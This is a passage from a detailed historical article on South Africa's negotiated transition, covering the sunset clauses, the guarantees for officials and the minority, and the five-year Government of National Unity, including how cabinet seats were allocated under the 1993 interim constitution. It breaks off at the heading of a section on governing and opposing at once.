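# South Africa's sunset clauses and Government of National Unity: temporary guarantees to an outgoing white minority

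## Who was giving up power, and what they feared

Between 1990 and 1994, South Africa's white government negotiated the end of its own rule in exchange for guarantees for the people who were losing power. Several of these were sunset clauses, legal provisions that expire on a stated date or event unless renewed. The best known gave every party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the new National Assembly a right to cabinet posts until 30 April 1999. In the resulting cabinet, called the Government of National Unity (GNU), Nelson Mandela governed alongside ministers from the party that had kept him in prison. Other guarantees protected officials' jobs and pensions, property, schools, the Afrikaans language and the position of established municipalities.

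### Apartheid and the parties

Apartheid, Afrikaans for "separateness", was the system of racial rule that the National Party (NP) built after winning the whites-only election of 1948. Officials classified every person as white, black, coloured (roughly, of mixed descent) or Indian, which determined where they could live and whether they could vote. The state reserved more than 80% of the land for whites. It assigned black South Africans to ethnic territories called homelands and treated them as citizens of those territories, not of South Africa. A new constitution in 1983 gave coloured and Indian voters their own chambers of Parliament, but the black majority still had none.

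White people made up about one in nine of the population. The nearest official count is the census of October 1996, for which Statistics South Africa's *Population group by province (percentages)* gives 76.7% African, 10.9% white, 8.9% coloured and 2.6% Indian or Asian. Statistics South Africa's *Citizenship by population group* lists 4.4 million white people in a population of 40.6 million. White people were a minority in every province, with their largest share, 23.2%, in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg and Pretoria. Changing the division of powers between the centre and the provinces therefore could not give them a province where they were the majority.

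The NP had its roots among Afrikaners, the Afrikaans-speaking descendants of mainly Dutch settlers, and F. W. de Klerk led it from 1989. Its main opponent was the African National Congress (ANC), a liberation movement with an armed wing, which was allied with the Communist Party and the largest trade-union federation. The Inkatha Freedom Party (IFP) was a mainly Zulu party led by Mangosuthu Buthelezi, who also headed the KwaZulu homeland's government. Buthelezi wanted a strong, largely self-governing region and distrusted any deal the ANC and the NP made between themselves.

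Some whites to the right of the NP rejected majority rule altogether. The Conservative Party, the official opposition in the last white-elected chamber, refused to contest the 1994 election. Constand Viljoen, a retired head of the defence force, led another part of the white right, first in an umbrella movement called the Afrikaner Volksfront and then in a new party, the Freedom Front. Many of these whites wanted a *volkstaat*, a separate Afrikaner territory.

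Some alliances crossed racial lines. In October 1992 Buthelezi and the leaders of two other homelands joined the Conservative Party and other white groups in the Concerned South Africans Group. South African History Online's *Negotiating an end to the deadlock* calls it the country's first formal alliance of black and white right-wing organisations, and attributes it to a shared fear of an ANC majority government.

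### From February 1990 to 1999

The transfer of power took a little over four years, and the longest-running promise about the cabinet ran for another five.

- 2 February 1990: De Klerk lifts the ban on the ANC and other movements. Mandela leaves prison nine days later.
- December 1991: Formal talks open at the Convention for a Democratic South Africa. They break down in May 1992.
- 17 March 1992: De Klerk asks white voters whether negotiations should continue, and 68.3% vote yes.
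- 26 September 1992: Mandela and De Klerk sign the Record of Understanding, which reopens the way to multi-party talks.
- April to November 1993: A wider group of parties negotiates the interim constitution. The old Parliament then enacts it, because the NP insists on legal continuity.
- 26 to 29 April 1994: South Africans of all races vote for the first time. The interim constitution takes effect on 27 April.
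- 8 May 1996: The Constitutional Assembly, made up of the two new houses of Parliament sitting together, adopts a final constitution. It amends the text on 11 October, according to ICL's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996), and the final constitution replaces the interim one on 4 February 1997.
- June 1999: The second general election follows the expiry of the cabinet guarantee on 30 April.

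### A promise that only the ANC could keep

The NP government still commanded an army, but it agreed to give up power partly because refusing was becoming harder to sustain. South African History Online recounts that more than 90% of the workforce heeded an ANC-led general strike in August 1992, and that De Klerk's own finance minister, Derek Keys, confirmed that the economy was in dire straits. But the NP had not been defeated, and its ability to stall or use force still gave it bargaining power.

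The NP could not easily make sure it would get what it was promised in return for giving up power. A commitment problem exists when a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise now not to use that strength. The NP controlled the army, the police and the administration before the election, but the ANC would control them afterwards and could rewrite any bargain that rested on its word alone.

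Under section 235 of the South African Government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, Act 200 of 1993* (1993), the interim constitution, De Klerk and his ministers stayed in office until the newly elected president took over and national executive authority passed to him. If the ANC had simply promised in 1993 to leave white civil servants in their posts, its leaders might have meant it. But they would have had to act on the promise only after the NP had lost its means of punishing a breach, and by then they would have had to answer to voters who had good reason to want the posts for themselves. A careful NP negotiator would therefore have discounted the promise, however much he trusted Mandela.

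The ANC also had to worry about what the other side would do with power, though for a shorter time. An outgoing government can use its last months to give away land, sign contracts and promote its friends. South African History Online describes a row over the NP's transfer of large tracts of land to homeland governments while talks continued. The negotiators put several checks on the old ministers. A multi-party body, the Transitional Executive Council, could block their use of executive power. Once officials had certified the election result, De Klerk needed the agreement of the leader of the largest party before acting. A commission under a judge could later undo contracts, appointments and promotions made in the old state's institutions from 27 April 1993 to 30 September 1994 if it found them improper or unjustifiable.

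The NP needed its protection after the handover to come from rules that a simple majority could not change. The interim constitution required the votes of two-thirds of the members of both houses, sitting together, for most amendments. It also contained Constitutional Principles that the final constitution had to meet, and these could not be amended. The ANC won just under 63% of the vote in 1994, so it could not reach two-thirds alone. These rules did not remove the commitment problem, because a government with the army behind it can ignore a court. The NP was betting that an ANC government would not want to do so.

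### What there was to lose

White South Africans did not all have the same thing at stake, and a guarantee that reassured one group could be worthless to another.

NP politicians stood to lose office. Their party had governed for 46 years, and under ordinary majority rule a party with a fifth of the vote goes into opposition. They also had a personal interest in their pensions. Section 246 of the interim constitution preserved the pensions of past and present political office-bearers and barred any reduction.

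Civil servants, police officers and soldiers feared dismissal or a worthless pension. They had unusual leverage, because an ANC government would need them from its first day to pay salaries and keep police stations open. According to South African History Online, the ANC leadership adopted a strategy paper by the Communist leader Joe Slovo in November 1992 that treated the security forces and the civil service as crucial to stability during the transition. It concluded that the settlement had to include job security and retrenchment packages.

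Some of the same people feared prosecution. Members of the security forces had committed crimes in defence of apartheid, and a new government could put them on trial. In September 1992 the NP minister Kobie Coetsee tried to make the release of ANC prisoners conditional on a general amnesty, but the ANC refused. The issue stayed open until the very end of drafting, and the interim constitution closes with a promise of amnesty for political offences on both sides.

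Farmers, homeowners and business people worried about their land and capital. Apartheid law had determined who could own most of the country's land, and the ANC had long called for land redistribution and for public ownership of mines and banks. Existing owners also faced a legal threat, because the interim constitution protected property but gave people dispossessed under racial laws a right to claim restitution.

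Afrikaans speakers could expect their language to lose status. It had been one of two official languages, with its own state-funded schools and universities, and it was about to become one of eleven. Many white parents, whatever language they spoke, wanted to keep control of the schools their children attended. Residents of white suburbs had a similar interest in municipal budgets, since enlarged cities would spend local taxes on the townships as well.

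The white right wanted Afrikaner self-government, which no cabinet seat could provide. Nearly a third of white voters had opposed continuing the talks in 1992, and some on the right were ready to fight. Two days before the election, a car bomb killed nine people in Johannesburg. Viljoen chose to bargain, and a document in the We the People SA archive of constitution-making papers records that he negotiated with both the ANC and the NP, first for the Volksfront and then for the Freedom Front.

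The bargaining led to a late amendment to the interim constitution, which the State President's Office published on 3 March 1994 as the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Amendment Act, 1994*. It created a 20-member council to study a *volkstaat* and added Principle XXXIV, which left room for self-determination by communities with a common culture and language. According to another paper in the We the People SA archive, the addition was meant to win the widest possible acceptance of the constitution. On 23 April, three days before voting began, the Freedom Front, the ANC and the government signed an accord. It provided for negotiation about self-determination, according to a further paper in the archive, but did not grant any territory.

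Hardly any of these guarantees named white people. Any party with 20 seats could claim ministers, and any community could found a school based on a common culture, language or religion, as long as the school did not discriminate by race. The Constitutional Principles required the final constitution to prohibit racial discrimination, which ruled out openly racial privileges. The NP therefore had to protect a racial minority through general rules that would also serve other groups, including the IFP.

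### Three kinds of guarantee

Writers often use "sunset clauses" for the whole package. That is misleading, because only part of it had an expiry date.

The sunset clauses proper fixed in advance when each protection would end. The right to cabinet seats lasted until 30 April 1999, as did a bar on early general elections, which allowed an exception after a vote of no confidence. A special tribunal for disputes over the reorganisation of state jobs lapsed after one year, except for cases already before it. A rule reserving half the wards in certain municipalities for the area of the established town applied only to the first local election.

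Interim guarantees had no expiry date of their own, but they were part of a constitution that was due to be replaced. The Constitutional Assembly had two years from the National Assembly's first sitting to pass the final text. Section 247, for example, required a government to negotiate in good faith with a school's governing body before changing that body's powers. A headmaster could rely on that while the interim constitution lasted, which turned out to be 33 months. After that, the protection depended on what the Constitutional Assembly chose to write into the final constitution. The property clause was in the same position, at least in form, since none of the Constitutional Principles mentions property by name.

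Lasting guarantees were meant to remain in force under the final constitution. The Principles required independent courts, special majorities for constitutional amendments, protection for language diversity, and a fair pension for every public servant. A later Parliament could still change these guarantees by amending the constitution with a large enough majority. Amnesty lasts because it takes effect once, when a person receives it, and needs no renewal.

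The rules guaranteeing cabinet seats were in chapter 6 of the interim constitution and would have lapsed with it in February 1997. The negotiators prevented that with Principle XXXII, which required the final constitution to keep substantially the same arrangements until 30 April 1999, more than two years later. The South African Government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996) did so in Schedule 6.

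The table gives the main guarantees. "IC" is the interim constitution, "FC" the final constitution, and "Principle" a Constitutional Principle in Schedule 4 of the interim constitution.

| Guarantee | Legal source | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet seats for parties with 20 or more Assembly seats | IC s. 88; Principle XXXII; FC Schedule 6, item 9 | Until 30 April 1999 |
| Binding rules for the authors of the final constitution | IC ss. 71–74 and Schedule 4 | Until the Constitutional Court certified the final text |
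| Continued employment of officials | IC s. 236; FC Schedule 6, item 24 | No date; from 1997 an ordinary Act of Parliament could end it |
| Officials' pensions | IC s. 212(7); Principle XXX | Protection of accrued value: interim; right to a fair pension: lasting |
| Amnesty for political offences | Closing section of IC; FC Schedule 6, item 22 | Permanent for those who received it |
| Property and compensation | IC s. 28 | Interim; the final constitution has its own property clause |
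| Status of Afrikaans; powers of school governing bodies | IC ss. 3 and 247; Principle XI | Specific rules: interim; protection of language diversity: lasting |
| Council to study a *volkstaat* | IC chapter 11A; FC Schedule 6, item 20 | No date; from 1997 an ordinary Act of Parliament could end it |
| Half the wards for established municipal areas | IC s. 245(3) | First local election only |
| Powers of the provinces | IC s. 62(2); Principle XVIII | Lasting; the final constitution could not make them substantially weaker |

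## How a demand for a permanent veto became a five-year term

In September 1991 the NP proposed a system in which no majority party could ever govern alone. Over the next two years the negotiators reduced this to guaranteed cabinet seats for five years, with no power to block the majority's decisions.

### The opening demand

The National Party's *Constitutional Rule in a Participatory Democracy* (1991), which De Klerk sent to party members on 4 September, proposed replacing the single president with a collective Presidency of the leaders of the three largest parties in the lower house. They would make decisions and appoint a multi-party cabinet by consensus, and perhaps rotate the chair annually. If their parties did not together represent a majority of voters, more leaders would join until they did. With the 1994 election results, Mandela, De Klerk and Buthelezi would have been joint heads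 of state, and De Klerk, with a fifth of the vote, could have blocked anything Mandela proposed.

The upper house would hold a second veto. Every region would have the same number of seats, and each party with a set level of support in a region would get an equal share of that region's seats. A party with 15% of a region's vote might therefore hold as many of its seats as a party with 60%. Constitutional amendments, and laws affecting the interests of minorities or regions, would need more than a simple majority in this house.

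In The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa's Ruling Party Presents Draft Program*, Christoffel van der Merwe, the NP's secretary-general, explained that the party wanted to avoid a "winner-takes-all system". The NP pointed to Western European coalitions and Switzerland's rotating chair. The comparison with coalitions was weak because most European parties share power when they need each other's votes. A party that wins a majority can usually govern without partners, which the NP's plan would never have allowed.

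The ANC, quoted by the journalist Norm Dixon in the Australian newspaper *Green Left Weekly*, answered that the proposals amounted to "an effective minority veto" and would hamstring Parliament and the executive. It cited Lebanon, where it said such an approach had ended in tragic conflict. The ANC had particular reason to fear paralysis because whites owned nearly all the property, and a government that could not act would leave that unchanged.

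### The deadlock of May 1992

At the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA), Working Group 2 had to settle how an elected body would adopt the final constitution. Its members could agree on wording that left their disputes unresolved. Richards and Phillips (1992) attached one such principle, from March, to *Status of Discussions in Working Group 2 Prior to CODESA II*, a memorandum to the convention's management committee. The principle promised minority parties "effective participation" consistent with democracy, but the members had added a note that it neither implied nor rejected a guaranteed place in the executive, simple majority rule, or minority vetoes.

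The NP at first wanted to require approval from 80% of the elected body for critical clauses of the constitution and then came down to 75%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In S. Africa*, while the ANC proposed two-thirds. In an assembly of 400, the size the parties later chose, blocking a clause would take 101 members under a 75% rule and 134 under a two-thirds rule.

By mid-May the parties had almost agreed on the figures. All three formal proposals before the group required majorities of 70% for most clauses and 75% for the bill of rights. The remaining dispute over the figures was mostly about the clauses on regional government, for which the government still wanted 75%. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Temporary Slowdown in S. Africa*, the ANC thought this could amount to a "white veto".

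Besides the five-point difference, Richards and Phillips listed three unresolved matters: how to read a time limit in the draft agreement, whether a Senate should have a say over the final constitution, and what would happen if the elected body deadlocked. NP officials said they could accept 70% only with a Senate that over-represented their party, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa Reform Talks Stumble on Constitution*. Either the higher threshold or such a Senate would have let the NP block clauses it opposed.

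The method for breaking a deadlock mattered just as much. One proposal, which otherwise matches the ANC's reported position, would have let a bare majority of delegates send their own text to a referendum after a set time. The ANC expected to win a majority, so it could have waited for the deadline instead of making concessions to win NP votes. This would have left the NP with little bargaining power, even with a blocking minority.

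A report by SARDC, a southern African research and documentation centre, quoted Sheila Camerer, an NP constitutional negotiator, as saying that accepting the ANC's terms "would be giving in and handing over power". De Klerk told the convention that his government did not want to perpetuate white minority rule and that the time for power-sharing had come. They could both have been sincere, because the NP was willing to share power but not to lose it.

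Despite the deadlock, the parties agreed on having a multi-party executive while the elected body wrote the constitution, and the draft already provided for this interim government of national unity. They disagreed about what would follow it.

### The NP retreats, and the ANC makes a short offer

On 26 May the ANC withdrew its compromise on the percentages. Three weeks later attackers killed more than forty residents of Boipatong, a township south of Johannesburg, and the ANC broke off talks, accusing the government of complicity. De Klerk and Mandela then argued by memorandum. De Klerk gave up both the demand for extra Senate seats for minority parties and the 75% rule for changing the structure of the regions, according to South African History Online. He also offered a general election if the constitution was not finished within three years, but the ANC wanted a limit of six months. Mandela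 welcomed the concessions but insisted that the NP abandon every form of minority veto.

In early September the ANC published its own plan for the interim period, under which a multiparty cabinet would take decisions by a two-thirds majority. This was a real concession, because a party with less than two-thirds of the cabinet would need partners for every disputed decision. But the arrangement would be short, because the elected body would have nine months to adopt a constitution and, if it failed, a newly elected one would have six more.

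The *Record of Understanding*, which Mandela and De Klerk signed on 26 September, notes that Roelf Meyer for the government and Cyril Ramaphosa for the ANC had meanwhile been meeting since 21 August. According to an extract published by PeaceRep, a University of Edinburgh project that collects peace agreements, a single elected chamber would write the constitution, bound only by principles agreed in advance, with a fixed time frame and a means of breaking deadlocks. The NP thereby gave up a Senate veto over the final text. The two sides also confirmed that there would be an interim government of national unity, but they did not fix its length or say whether power-sharing would continue after the interim period.

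### Slovo's case for a sunset clause

Joe Slovo publicly proposed an answer to the second question. He chaired the South African Communist Party and had been chief of staff of the ANC's armed wing, so few people in the movement could accuse him of being soft on the government. South African History Online traces the idea to Mandela, who floated "sunset clauses" in late December 1991, and the ANC's working committee considered them the following February. "Negotiations: What room for compromise?" (Slovo, 1992) appeared in the third-quarter issue of the party journal, *The African Communist*, which reached readers around October.

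Slovo believed the two sides had reached a stalemate. The apartheid government could no longer rule in the old way, but the ANC had not defeated it, and he saw no realistic prospect of seizing power soon. In the article, which Dixon (1992) quotes at length in *Winning democracy in South Africa*, Slovo argued that the ANC should first identify the points on which it could not compromise. It could then judge any other concession by whether it would permanently block the way to non-racial democracy. This test could allow a large temporary concession but would rule out even a modest veto that the ANC could never remove.

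He applied the test to the cabinet and to the state's employees:

- The constitution could make power-sharing compulsory for a fixed number of years. Parties would hold cabinet posts in proportion to their support, under decision-making rules that did not let the minority paralyse the government.
- Civil servants, police officers and soldiers could keep their existing contracts or receive compensation for retiring. Slovo also told an interviewer that the ANC should accept that there would be an amnesty, since no country had reached a settlement without addressing the question.

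In the interview *ANC radical softens his line* (Carlin, 1992), Slovo suggested three to five years of power-sharing, counted from the adoption of a new constitution, a range that matters for the later bargaining. He compared the result to Churchill's wartime government, in which a majority party made room for others without treating them as equals.

Slovo denied that he was trying to calm white fears for their own sake. "My motivation is purely selfish," he told Carlin. He reasoned that even with 70% of the vote, the ANC would win office but not control of the state, because the civil service, courts, army and police would be the same the day after the election as the day before. He thought most of these officials were racists by upbringing but "not political animals", and that their worry was keeping their jobs and pensions. If the ANC eased that worry, the minority who wanted to sabotage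 the new government would find fewer recruits.

### The quarrel inside the ANC alliance

The proposals set off a fierce argument, with both communists and non-communists opposing them. Hamill, in *The SACP since 1990*, names the communists Harry Gwala and Blade Nzimande among Slovo's opponents, along with Winnie Mandela and Pallo Jordan, who did not belong to the party.

Jordan, a member of the ANC's working committee, made the fullest attack. He wrote that Slovo's proposals and the ANC's draft strategy showed "deep seated pessimism". They made negotiation the main strategy instead of one method among several, he argued, and sought common ground with an enemy the ANC should be confronting. Jordan thought the plan for officials was the most dangerous part, and that by keeping on the old police and army the ANC would be "building its own funeral pyre". He regarded them as fifth columnists and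 argued that leniency from democrats had always emboldened repressive forces.

Jordan also argued that while the ANC might well choose a coalition after winning an election, a constitution that forced one on it would deny the voters self-determination from the start. This objection did not depend on any forecast of how the army would behave. We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* includes the argument in its account of a debate in the ANC's National Executive Committee.

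Sam Shilowa, a trade-union leader, wrote a reply to Slovo arguing against compromising for the government's sake. Winnie Mandela complained that leaders were leaving ordinary members behind. She told Noakes in *Which way to a democratic South Africa?* that people had not made their sacrifices for a deal between the elites of the oppressed and the oppressors. Jeremy Cronin, a communist who defended Slovo, objected that most of the critics struck militant poses and offered no realistic alternative.

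Slovo answered in the weekly *New Nation* in late November, in an interview that Dixon abridged. He said he rejected permanent power-sharing unconditionally and had suggested only extending a government of national unity that the ANC had already accepted for the constitution-writing period. The parties would not share power equally, he said, because the largest would set the direction.

Slovo answered the charge of pessimism by saying that the balance of forces favoured the ANC, which was why the government was negotiating at all. But the ANC had not won, and nobody could promise that its position would be stronger in two years. Meanwhile the deteriorating economy was making life worse for most black South Africans and weakening the movement's ability to keep them mobilised. Slovo made the same point to Daniels (1992), who interviewed him for *The Spectator* and asked whether the compromise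 was strategic or tactical. He said it was neither, and that each side had recognised what it could not do.

He conceded that minority parties might use their cabinet seats to obstruct the government, and said it would be foolhardy to rely on co-option alone. He expected popular mobilisation and an electoral mandate to keep them in check.

Slovo and Jordan both thought the old state's personnel could wreck a new democracy, but they disagreed about how to make these people less dangerous. Slovo's case was more practical, because Jordan's approach required the ANC to remove or overpower institutions it did not yet control. Jordan's second objection was harder to answer, because the coalition would still be compulsory during its fixed term, and voters could not put one party in sole charge until the term ended. Slovo could only reply that this restriction would end on a known date.

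### What the ANC adopted in November 1992

The ANC turned the debate into policy in its strategy paper of November 1992, known as *Strategic Perspective*. South African History Online credits Slovo with the paper, but Dixon describes it as an ANC document that followed the broad outline of Slovo's article. Three versions from a four-week period survive, and the changes between them give some idea of what the critics achieved.

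The earliest is in the ANC's *National Working Committee Documents* (1992), prepared for a meeting on 27 October. The documents follow Slovo closely. They state that neither side had been defeated, and that even after a new constitution the ANC might need to consider a government of national unity with itself and the NP as the main players. They include no safeguard against obstruction by the NP.

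By 18 November, the ANC's *Negotiations* (1992) no longer contained the remark about neither side being defeated. It also included a new condition that parties that lost the election must not be able to paralyse the government.

A week later, the ANC's National Executive Committee adopted the final text, also titled *Negotiations* (1992). It went further than the earlier version, stating that a unity government must not delay or obstruct an orderly transition to majority rule and was "fundamentally different" from power-sharing that entrenched minority vetoes. The committee also put majority rule at the start of the document as its basic principle and changed a possible "general amnesty" to one "based on disclosure and justice".

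Jordan and his allies therefore lost the argument over whether to share power, but the conditions they might have wanted grew stricter with each draft. In the final text, the ANC accepted that power-sharing might continue under a new constitution but did not say for how long.

### Five years as a minimum and a maximum

In early December 1992, negotiators from the ANC and the government spent four days together at D'Nyala, a nature reserve in the north-west of the country. They settled nothing of substance, but they got to know each other. In further meetings from 20 January to 4 February 1993, the NP gave up its demand for a collective presidency. There would be one head of state, with a multi-party cabinet serving under him.

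On 12 February, deputy minister Fanus Schoeman announced that the government and the ANC had agreed to a government of national unity that would hold office for five years after the first election (Deseret News, *S. African government and ANC agree to 5 years of power sharing*). Mandela confirmed the plan on British television the next day, though the ANC's leadership and De Klerk's cabinet had yet to approve it (Deseret News, *Mandela confirms 5-year power-sharing plan*).

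Five years was the shortest term that one side wanted for the unity government and the longest that the ANC would accept. The phrase "at least five years" appears in both the news agency report of Schoeman's announcement and South African History Online's account of the January talks. The ANC's executive met from 16 to 18 February and decided, according to South African History Online, that the unity government could stay in office while the new constitution took effect but had to end within five years of the first vote.

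The executive's papers from that meeting show that the parties were still far apart in principle. The ANC's *Negotiations Commission Report to National Executive Committee* (1993), dated three days after Schoeman's announcement, lists the ANC as favouring a limited period and majority rule, and the government as favouring power-sharing of unlimited duration, written into the constitution. The resolution that followed, published by the ANC (1993), opens by rejecting the NP's power-sharing proposal, although The Independent's *Mandela agrees to postponement of majority rule* had reported a secret deal to share power. The ANC had agreed to a coalition with an end date but refused the permanent system that the NP meant by "power-sharing".

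The parties had still not agreed on how the cabinet would vote. An ANC official admitted in The Christian Science Monitor's *A Historic Compromise for South Africa* that it was hard to find a midpoint between consensus and majority rule. Mandela, De Klerk, Ramaphosa and Meyer settled the question only on 16 November 1993, when they met to resolve the last disputes. The Constitutional Court Trust's *Background to Multi-party Negotiations* lists among the terms a five-year unity government and no veto in the cabinet. Dixon (1993), in *South Africa's interim constitution passed*, credits a last-minute concession by De Klerk with allowing the negotiating forum to agree on the interim constitution.

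The proposals from 1991 to 1993 changed in two respects at once.

| Proposal | How long parties would share power | What a minority could block |
|---|---|---|
| NP, September 1991 | Permanently | Any decision of the collective Presidency |
| ANC, September 1992 | Nine months, with six more after a fresh election if needed | Cabinet decisions, if it held more than a third of the votes |
| Slovo, October 1992 | Three to five years after a new constitution | Nothing that would paralyse the government |
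| ANC and government, February 1993 | Five years from the first election | Not settled |
| Final deal, November 1993 | Five years | Nothing in the cabinet |

The ANC got the veto removed partly by agreeing to share power for longer. In September 1992 it would have accepted a two-thirds rule in the cabinet for little more than a year. Fourteen months later it accepted NP ministers for five years, but only if they could not block the majority.

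The ANC also benefited from when the five years began. Slovo had wanted a term of three to five years, counted from the adoption of the new constitution. That happened in May 1996, so his term would have ended between May 1999 and May 2001. The negotiators counted from the first election instead, and the guarantee expired on 30 April 1999, about the earliest date his proposal would have allowed.

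### What each side thought it had bought

ANC leaders expected the coalition to restrain the NP. Albie Sachs, a member of the executive, recalled urging colleagues to see the unity government as an opportunity rather than a trap. He argued that De Klerk and his ministers would be easier to control inside the government than outside it "creating mayhem", and that they would share responsibility for social and economic reconstruction. *Strategic Perspective* had given similar reasons, arguing that a unity government would provide stability in the early years and commit all parties to dismantling apartheid.

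Sachs's recollection is hard to date. We the People SA puts the story under July and August 1993 and describes a two-day debate that ended with the executive accepting unity government. The ANC's own papers date its acceptance in principle to November 1992 and the five-year limit to February 1993. Sachs may have been remembering one of those earlier meetings, or a later one at which the argument resumed. We the People SA also says the ANC guaranteed public servants' jobs for at least five years as part of the package, whereas the November 1992 text said only that it might be necessary to address job security.

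The NP gained a continued place in government. Meyer later wrote that the party "felt secure in the belief that it still had a key role to play" and could therefore accept eventual majority rule. The February agreement also protected that role by not requiring a new election once the final constitution was adopted, so the ANC could not use an early poll to end the coalition.

It is harder to establish why the NP gave up the veto, because its leaders had good reason to present a retreat as a choice. Hamill describes a cabinet divided over strategy. Hernus Kriel, Kobie Coetsee and other conservatives wanted to beat the ANC at the polls through an alliance with Inkatha, other homeland parties, and coloured and Indian politicians. Meyer, Dawie de Villiers and Leon Wessels thought the ANC's support was so large that only a deal with it would last. De Klerk had tried to keep both groups on his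 side, but from September 1992 he moved steadily towards Meyer's. Hamill says Slovo's article helped by persuading the reformers that the ANC would accept a comprehensive settlement.

The conservatives' plan was also failing. The Record of Understanding had ruptured the NP's relations with Buthelezi, the ally the plan needed most. In November 1992 investigators from the Goldstone Commission, the official inquiry into political violence, raided a military intelligence unit and found evidence of a dirty-tricks campaign against the ANC. De Klerk dismissed 16 officers, including two generals, and suspended seven more. This made it hard for him to insist that the country needed his party's permanent consent to be governed well. It seems likely that the NP dropped its demand for a veto mainly because it could no longer get one, and that the five-year term made this easier for its ministers to accept.

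De Klerk may not have regarded the end date as final. In Meyer's account, the NP was reconciled to majority rule in 1993. Yet according to *ANC rejects continued power sharing* (Dixon, 1996), De Klerk told an NP conference in January 1996 that the biggest parties needed to find ways to keep working together beyond 1999. The ANC ruled out any extension.

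## Seats in the cabinet, 1994 to 1999

The negotiators wrote the five-year coalition into chapter 6 of the interim constitution. A party's seats in the National Assembly determined its share of the ministers, and the president could not reduce that share. The rules on how those ministers would take part in decisions were much looser. The NP therefore had no guarantee that its ministers would influence decisions, and it left the cabinet after two years.

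### Which parties qualified

Under section 88, a party with at least 20 seats could claim ministers only if it had "decided to participate" in the unity government. Section 84 let any party with at least 80 seats name an Executive Deputy President. Seven parties won seats in 1994, and three qualified for ministers.

| Party | Share of vote | Seats | Right to ministers | Right to a deputy president |
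|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANC | 62.7% | 252 | Yes | Yes |
| NP | 20.4% | 82 | Yes | Yes |
| IFP | 10.5% | 43 | Yes | No |
| Freedom Front | 2.2% | 9 | No | No |
| Democratic Party | 1.7% | 7 | No | No |
| Pan Africanist Congress | 1.2% | 5 | No | No |
| African Christian Democratic Party | 0.5% | 2 | No | No |

The NP won 82 seats, two more than the 80 that entitled a party to name a deputy president. It would have had the post with fewer seats as long as it came second, because section 84(2) let the two largest parties each name a deputy president if no more than one party reached 80. Thabo Mbeki became deputy president for the ANC and De Klerk for the NP.

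These rights depended on how many votes a party won, so they protected white people only to the extent that white people voted for a party that qualified. The Freedom Front was not entitled to a cabinet seat, and neither was the Democratic Party, the small liberal party that had opposed apartheid in the old white Parliament.

The NP was no longer a purely white party. Analysts have estimated that only about half of its voters were white and that most of the others were coloured or Indian. It won the Western Cape, where coloured people were the majority. De Klerk's ministers therefore owed their posts to a mixed electorate, although the party had bargained for the guarantee when only whites could vote for the NP.

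### Working out the shares

Section 88(3) set out the calculation. With the full 27 ministries, it went as follows:

1. Add the seats of the participating parties: 252 + 82 + 43 = 377.
2. Divide by the number of ministries plus one, and drop everything after the second decimal: 377 ÷ 28 = 13.46. This is the quota, the number of seats that earns one ministry.
3. Divide each party's seats by the quota: 18.72 for the ANC, 6.09 for the NP and 3.19 for the IFP.
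4. Give each party the whole number: 18, 6 and 3.

That used up all 27 ministries. Any left over would have gone to the parties with the largest fractions, starting with the ANC, at 0.72.

The formula also guaranteed at least one ministry to any participating party that met the 20-seat threshold, because the quota for 27 ministries would have been 14.28 seats even if every party in the Assembly had joined. Section 94 applied the same method to deputy ministers. For the 13 deputy posts Mandela started with, it gives nine to the ANC, three to the NP and one to the IFP.

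The first cabinet matched the calculation exactly. Section 88 required the president and the party leaders to seek consensus on which ministries each party would receive and who would fill them. If they could not agree, Mandela had the final say on the ministries, and each party's leader had the final say on which of its members would fill them.

The ANC kept defence, policing, justice and foreign affairs. The NP received finance, agriculture, minerals and energy, environmental affairs, welfare and constitutional development. The IFP received home affairs (under Buthelezi), correctional services, and a ministry for arts, culture, science and technology. Some closely related portfolios were split between parties. Kraai van Niekerk of the NP ran agriculture, but land affairs, the ministry that would handle redistribution, went to Derek Hanekom of the ANC.

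The same split applied to dismissals. Mandela could remove an NP minister without De Klerk's agreement if he judged it necessary "in the interest of good government", but De Klerk would then name the replacement. When Abe Williams left the welfare ministry in 1996, another NP politician, Patrick McKenzie, replaced him.

De Klerk's position was safer than his ministers'. Only his party could replace him, unless two-thirds of all members of both houses voted to impeach him, and the ANC did not have that many members.

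### A voice without a veto

Once in the cabinet, the smaller parties had three different kinds of claim on the president's attention, depending on the decision.

Under section 82(2), Mandela had only to consult his two deputies on developing national policy, managing the cabinet, appointing ambassadors and commissions of inquiry, making international agreements, calling referendums and granting pardons. De Klerk had a right to be heard on these matters, but Mandela could go ahead over his objection.

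On other matters, including the distribution of ministries, Mandela had to act "after consultation" with the party leaders. Under section 233(4), this meant he had to consult them in good faith and seriously consider their views, but the decision was still his.

Section 82(3) had the strongest wording. It required the president to exercise all his remaining powers "in consultation with the Cabinet", which under section 233(3) meant that the cabinet had to concur. This did not give the NP the veto it had asked for since 1991, because section 233(3) also provided that a body of several people would give its concurrence "in accordance with its own decision-making procedures". The constitution prescribed no such procedures for the cabinet, set no majority and gave no party a right to block.

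Section 89(2) of the interim constitution, in the text published by the South African Government, required the cabinet to consider "the consensus-seeking spirit" of a unity government "as well as the need for effective government". Ministers could cite the first consideration to delay a decision or the second to push it through.

A court could have checked the number of NP ministers by simple arithmetic, but it would have found it much harder to decide whether ministers had acted in the right spirit at a cabinet meeting. Section 82 allowed the president to refer constitutional disputes between parties to the Constitutional Court but did not require him to.

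The first cabinet, including the president and his deputies, had 30 members: 20 from the ANC, seven from the NP and three from the IFP. The ANC held exactly two-thirds of the seats, so even the two-thirds rule it had offered in 1992 would have given De Klerk very little. The NP and the IFP together could not have blocked a decision.

The smaller parties did gain one narrow power of refusal after the election. Derek Keys, the NP finance minister whom Mandela had kept on, resigned in mid-1994. His successor, the banker Chris Liebenberg, belonged to no party and was not a member of Parliament. An annotated text of the interim constitution on the legal site LegalB shows that an amendment in September 1994 enabled his appointment by allowing one minister from outside Parliament, in addition to the 27. The amendment left the party formula unchanged.

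The amendment required the president to make this appointment "in consultation with" the deputy presidents and the leaders of the participating parties. These individuals had no collective procedure by which a majority could outvote one of them, so on the most natural reading, De Klerk and Buthelezi could each have blocked the appointment. The drafters could therefore have written a veto for other posts, but they did so only for this one. The president could still dismiss the minister after consulting the others, without needing their agreement.

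### Governing and opposing at once

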